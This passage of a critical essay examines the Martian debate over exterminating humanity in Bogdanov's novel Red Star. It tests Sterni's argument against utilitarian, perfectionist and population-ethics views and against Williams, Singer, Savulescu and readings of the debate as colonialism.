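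Leonid leaves the hospital to rejoin the revolution, and a splinter from his own grenade wounds him in the chest. Netti comes to his bedside in a veil. When he asks about the murder, she says that he was ill and that it will never keep them from their common goal (p. 140). By the next day they have both disappeared.

Bogdanov describes the Martians' later policy in the foreword to *Engineer Menni*, his 1913 novel about Mars's capitalist past. Leonid is living on Mars again and works as a translator for a new unit attached to the Colonial Group. The Martians have decided "for the immediate future" not to interfere directly in Earth's affairs (p. 145). They will study humanity and gradually acquaint it with their civilization. This is close to what Netti asked for, but Leonid's reason for it resembles Sterni's warning about handing over Martian technology. He says that if the Martians' discoveries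 about the structure of matter became known on Earth, its militaristic rulers would gain new weapons and devastate the planet within months.

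## Where the positions part, and how critics read the debate

Sterni often sounds like a utilitarian. He compares the sizes of two populations, weighs the pain of one mass killing against the pain people already cause each other, and cares more about how much good life there is than about who lives it. But he also ranks forms of life, which a utilitarian has no reason to do, and his own figures show how heavily his argument depends on that ranking.

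### The sum with equal weights

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, with every being's counted equally. About 1.7 billion people lived on Earth in 1908. In Bogdanov's novel, the Martian surplus grows by 20 to 25 million a year once food runs short (p. 115). If a Martian life counts for as much as a human one, it would take 68 years at the higher rate, or 85 at the lower, before the additional Martians equaled in number the people killed to make room for them. If Sterni means Martian years, it would take nearly twice as long. Those years would run from the start of the shortage. Sterni wants Earth settled before then, so humanity might be dead for decades before the first Martian was born who could not have lived on Mars.

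This sum leaves out every human who would have been born later. Sterni counts unborn Martians, so he has no good reason to leave out unborn humans. Suppose humanity had stayed at 1.7 billion. By the time the extra Martians reached that number, they would have lived, in total, only half as many years as the humans would have lived over the same period. They would need 136 to 170 years to catch up. In fact, humanity passed eight billion in 2022, at about the time the Martian surplus would have approached 1.7 billion at Sterni's lower rate.

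A utilitarian could still try to defend Sterni's conclusion. Martians live longer and more peacefully than humans, so each might add more well-being to the total. Ten years into the shortage, when there would be 215 to 270 million extra Martians, each would need six to eight times the well-being of an average human to balance the loss of humanity. That is hard to believe, but the required ratio falls as the Martian population grows. Sterni also says that Earth has eight times the riches of Mars, so it might eventually support many more Martians than humans. Over a long enough period, the Martians' total well-being could exceed that of the humans they replaced.

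This is probably the best utilitarian case for extermination, but Sterni does not make it. It also fails if the Martians have a third option. A utilitarian has to compare all the options, including Netti's proposal to limit births until chemists can make protein. If the Martians paused their growth for ten years and then resumed it at the old rate, they would always have 200 to 250 million fewer people than without the pause. That is about a seventh of the number they would have to kill. They could also end a pause at any time, but could not undo an unnecessary extermination.

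### Counting only some humans

Sterni gets a quicker answer because he counts only the few million conscious socialists on the human side, and the Martian surplus exceeds that number from the first year of the shortage. He can leave out everyone else only because he is a perfectionist, someone who holds that more highly developed forms of life are worth more in themselves.

Sterni's perfectionism fits poorly with his appeal to numbers. He calls Martians human in an "incomparably fuller sense," but if their lives are beyond comparison with human ones, the numbers should not matter, and he could make the same case for a single Martian child. His principle is that a higher form of life must not be sacrificed for a lower one. Yet the Martian form of life would survive with billions of members even if its population stopped growing. A perfectionist might regret that it did not spread further,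 but would need another reason to think that its spread justified killing.

Sterni also applies his standard only to humans. He judges them by what they have achieved and finds that only a small minority qualify, but he counts every unborn Martian in full just for being Martian, though nobody can know what any of them will strive for. A perfectionist who judged both peoples the same way would have to compare living humans with living Martians, or the future of one people with the future of the other. Netti does something like the second when she compares humans with her own ancestors at the same stage. She and Sterni both judge peoples by their development, but they disagree about what to measure and when.

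### Whether the unborn can outweigh the living

Sterni and the total utilitarian both believe that the world is worse for lacking people who might have lived happily in it, a view many philosophers reject. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On his view, if a Martian couple has no child, nobody has missed anything. The only Martians who could complain about a limit on births are those already alive, who might not have the children they wanted or might lose the confidence in common growth that Enno described. These losses are real but much smaller than losing one's life.

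It seems wrong to have a child who will know nothing but pain, even though that child does not exist yet. If future misery is a reason against creating someone, it is not obvious that Narveson is right to treat future happiness as no reason in favor.

The opposite view, that only total well-being matters, also has a problem, as Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It implies that for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It should trouble Sterni, who prizes the harmony of Martian life. If he relied on the total view to count the interests of unborn Martians, he would also have to favor crowding Mars, and then Earth, well past the point of comfort, as long as total well-being kept rising.

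Netti seems to accept that unborn Martians count for something, since she calls limiting births a sacrifice. But she does not need to settle this dispute, because her comparison with the midwife requires only that killing a person is much worse than not creating one. A total utilitarian would have to reject that claim as a basic principle but might accept it as a working rule, because killing also causes fear and grief, and a birth can often be postponed.

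### Williams and the well-meaning aliens

Even if Sterni had his facts right and Martian life were better by any reasonable standard, would humans have a reason to accept their own removal? Bernard Williams asks almost the same question at the end of *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. He is answering philosophers who regard a preference for human beings as "speciesism," a prejudice like racism.

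Williams starts by claiming that there is no cosmic point of view, so he rejects the Renaissance idea that humanity has a place, high or low, in the scheme of things. He thinks people who put human beings first are saying that humans are more important to them, and need not be claiming that humans are more important absolutely. People also value qualities such as intelligence and culture highly, but he thinks nobody can step outside every point of view and find that the universe is better for containing them.

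Sterni claims that the one Life in the universe will be "enriched" if Martian socialism replaces humanity. Williams would ask who could find it richer. The Martians might, but the humans would be dead, and there is no third party to judge between them.

In the essay's final pages, Williams imagines alien visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to rid humans painlessly of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Humans split into collaborators, who appeal to principles they share with the aliens, and resisters, who appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams regards this loyalty as an ethical idea that people already use whenever they help someone just because that person is human.

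He adds that the aliens might conclude from human history that these prejudices will never change, and that nothing will improve in this part of the universe "until we are removed." He argues that collaborators who balked at this could not be sure they weren't giving in to what they themselves would call a self-serving prejudice. He does not claim that the aliens would have to reach this conclusion, or that the collaborators would have to agree with it. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

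Sterni expects humans, even the socialists, to answer as Williams would, out of loyalty to their own kind. Williams considers that loyalty respectable, but Sterni treats it as a reason to kill the socialists too.

Williams gives Netti little that she could use at the meeting. If humans may stand by their species, Martians may presumably stand by theirs, and Sterni could stop ranking higher and lower life and tell his listeners to put Martians first. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who held that the tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down. This justifies a human in fighting back but gives the tiger no reason to stop. To restrain the Martians, Netti would have to appeal to something in their own outlook, as Williams appeals to the human outlook when he says that concern for other animals is already part of being humane.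 The Martian boy who cries over the dead lizard has the beginnings of such a concern.

### Singer, Savulescu and the meaning of "human"

Peter Singer, a utilitarian and one of the philosophers Williams criticizes, replied in 2009. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), which defends Williams, quotes the reply at length. Singer says the right answer to the question of which side we are on is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he says, people should reject the instinct to side with their species, just as they should reject the instinct to side with their tribe.

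Singer's conditions are strict, and Sterni meets none of them. He is not an impartial judge, since his own people would get the land. Removing humanity is not the only option, since the Martians can limit their births. His purpose is to let Martians go on multiplying, and the misery he expects from a long war would occur only if they invaded. Singer could therefore oppose Sterni without appealing to species loyalty. According to Williams, Singer also holds that whether it is wrong to destroy something depends on its actual characteristics, not its potential. Nearly all the humans Sterni would kill are self-aware beings with lives of their own, while the Martians he would make room for do not exist yet and so have no actual characteristics.

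Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who published a critique of Williams in 2010, is closer to Sterni's position. In the passages that Grau quotes, he defends "personism," the view that moral status depends on qualities such as rationality and self-awareness, and he holds that this status comes in degrees. He accepts that on this view smarter people have more of a right to live, and says that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line." He still thinks that a person attacked by a superior being may resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified, and self-interest could excuse resistance even if it were wrong.

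Savulescu's view would help Sterni only if Martians were vastly superior as individuals, and the novel suggests that they are not. Leonid finds their science baffling and their pace of work exhausting, but he recovers well enough to work among them, and his difficulties come in large part from his upbringing. Sterni objects to the society humans live in and to how few of them are trying to change it. The two peoples might therefore rank close together even on a scale of rational capacity. A preference for creating superior lives also does not by itself justify killing people to make room for them.

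Elsewhere in the essay, Williams imagines an observer who feels all the suffering in the world at once, and says such a being would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both reply that he has refuted only negative utilitarianism, the view that one should reduce suffering without regard to happiness. Sterni slips into something like this view when he defends painless killing on the ground that humans constantly make each other suffer. That reasoning could justify killing almost anyone, including the Martians, who by Enno's account have tragedies of their own. Grau thinks the replies miss the point, because no sane person who felt all that suffering would be consoled by also feeling the world's pleasures. He may be right about what a person could bear, but it doesn't follow that the suffering outweighs the happiness.

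Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary category, a matter of chromosomes and interbreeding. Grau defends Williams against him, as does Patrone in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013). Grau answers that when people value someone for being human, they rely on an everyday idea of a shared kind that is older than genetics. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon, and predicts that nobody would much care. Grau agrees, but concludes that people would still regard the silicon half as human.

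Grau's answer has an unexpected result in *Red Star*, where the Martians look human enough to pass on Earth with a mask and speak of two humanities. If Leonid and Netti both count as human in the everyday sense, loyalty to one's kind gives Martians a reason to protect the people of Earth. Sterni seems to take this idea seriously, because he does not deny outright that the people of Earth are human. He calls the best of them embryonic humans, which makes being human a matter of degree.

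### Difference, evolution and growth

Critics have paid more attention to what Sterni and Netti stand for than to the logic of their speeches. Graham likens Netti's speech to a plea for endangered species. He also notes that Mars represents socialism and Earth capitalism, which Marxists regard as successive stages of history (p. 247). Read this way, Sterni and Netti are arguing about how much of the old world a revolution may destroy. Graham finds in Netti a love of variety that would later set Bogdanov against the Soviet campaign to wipe out "the vestiges of capitalism." He also recalls that Lunacharsky wept when he heard that Bolshevik forces were shelling the Kremlin's art treasures.

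The reading fits Bogdanov's life better than it fits Netti's argument. If Earth stands for an earlier stage of the same history, her concession about sacrificing lower stages applies to it exactly. She defends Earth as a separate line of life, whereas a country's capitalist past belongs to the same line as what follows it.

Roman (2024), in *El comunismo en la trama de la vida*, reads Netti's claim that humans are different, and not merely lower, as a challenge to any ranking of species by evolution. He credits Sterni with the argument about the sun's energy, which is Netti's in the novel, and this makes her sound less committed to evolutionary thinking than she is. He admits that Bogdanov only hints at solidarity between species. But he also notices that both speakers overlook the children's questions at the lecture about Venus, about when human beings will arise there and what their bodies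 will be like. Netti wants the Martians to colonize Venus as far as they can, and Roman points out that an alliance between Mars and Earth would still have to plunder it. If Venus might one day produce its own kind of human, settlers could prevent that, and Netti's argument about what can never be replaced would count against her own plan.

Roman also mentions that many Russian biologists of the time thought scarcity encouraged cooperation, whereas British Darwinists stressed competition. Martian history fits the Russian view, since a poor planet produced a peaceful and united people. But the Martians had cooperated only with each other, and in the debate scarcity leads Sterni, one of their best minds, to propose the most extreme form of competition.

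Aleksandra and Milan Djurasovic trace the cause to the Martians' war on nature. They argue that this war unites Martian society but also dooms it, because the Martians relieve each shortage by exploiting something else and never ask how many people their planet can support. Ceylan (2023), in *Mars'ta ideal bir toplum*, likewise reads the flaws of Martian society as a sign that Bogdanov doubted a perfect order was possible. The Djurasovics explain well why the meeting has to choose between planets, but not why Sterni and Netti disagree, since both want Martian life to grow. A growing society with a firm rule against killing would have faced the same shortage and looked for another solution. The Djurasovics also say that the Martians never question their role as conquerors, which is a little unfair to Netti, who is willing to stop the growth for a time.

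### Sterni as a colonizer

e-flux's *Comrades in Deep Future* offers Bogdanov's Mars as a radical counterpoint to the space plans of billionaires such as Jeff Bezos. The debate complicates that contrast, because these socialists are planning mass colonization too, and one of them defends it with the familiar arguments of empire. For all his criticism of colonial policy, Sterni supports his claim to the land by pointing out how little of it humans use and how much Martians could teach them, and European settlers said much the same about the land they took. He also describes the exchange he has in mind as natural and reasonable before any human has heard of it.

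Bogdanov's readers had a recent example of a colony that moved from seizing land to extermination. Between 1904 and 1908, German troops killed most of the Herero people of South West Africa, who had risen against the settlers. Nothing in the debate refers to this, but H. G. Wells had already compared a Martian invasion to colonial extermination in *The War of the Worlds*, where he reminds readers who might condemn his Martians of what European settlers did to the Tasmanians. Bogdanov's version is more unsettling in one respect, because Sterni understands what colonial war does to the colonizers and wants to spare the Martians that by killing everyone at the outset. He never asks what killing all of humanity would do to them. Roman's paraphrase of Netti includes this objection, that the Martians would lose the peaceful character on which they base their claim to Earth, but Netti does not raise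 it in the novel.

Bogdanov is unlikely to have missed the contradiction. According to Graham, he wanted to widen Marxism into a criticism of every kind of domination, including those based on race, nationality and technical knowledge (p. 244). The Martians' technical knowledge gives them power over humanity, and Netti has that power as much as Sterni does. She speaks of an alliance, but she too expects the Martians to decide when humans are ready for it.

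Williams observes that the only question about other animals is how humans should treat them, because animals cannot argue back. He adds that a man who thought this way about women or people of another race would already be prejudiced. The Colonial Group discusses humanity in this way. Sterni predicts what humans would say to an offer of land, but nobody suggests testing his prediction by making the offer. The one human who could have spoken for humanity is on Mars, is recovering well, and has asked to attend the meetings.
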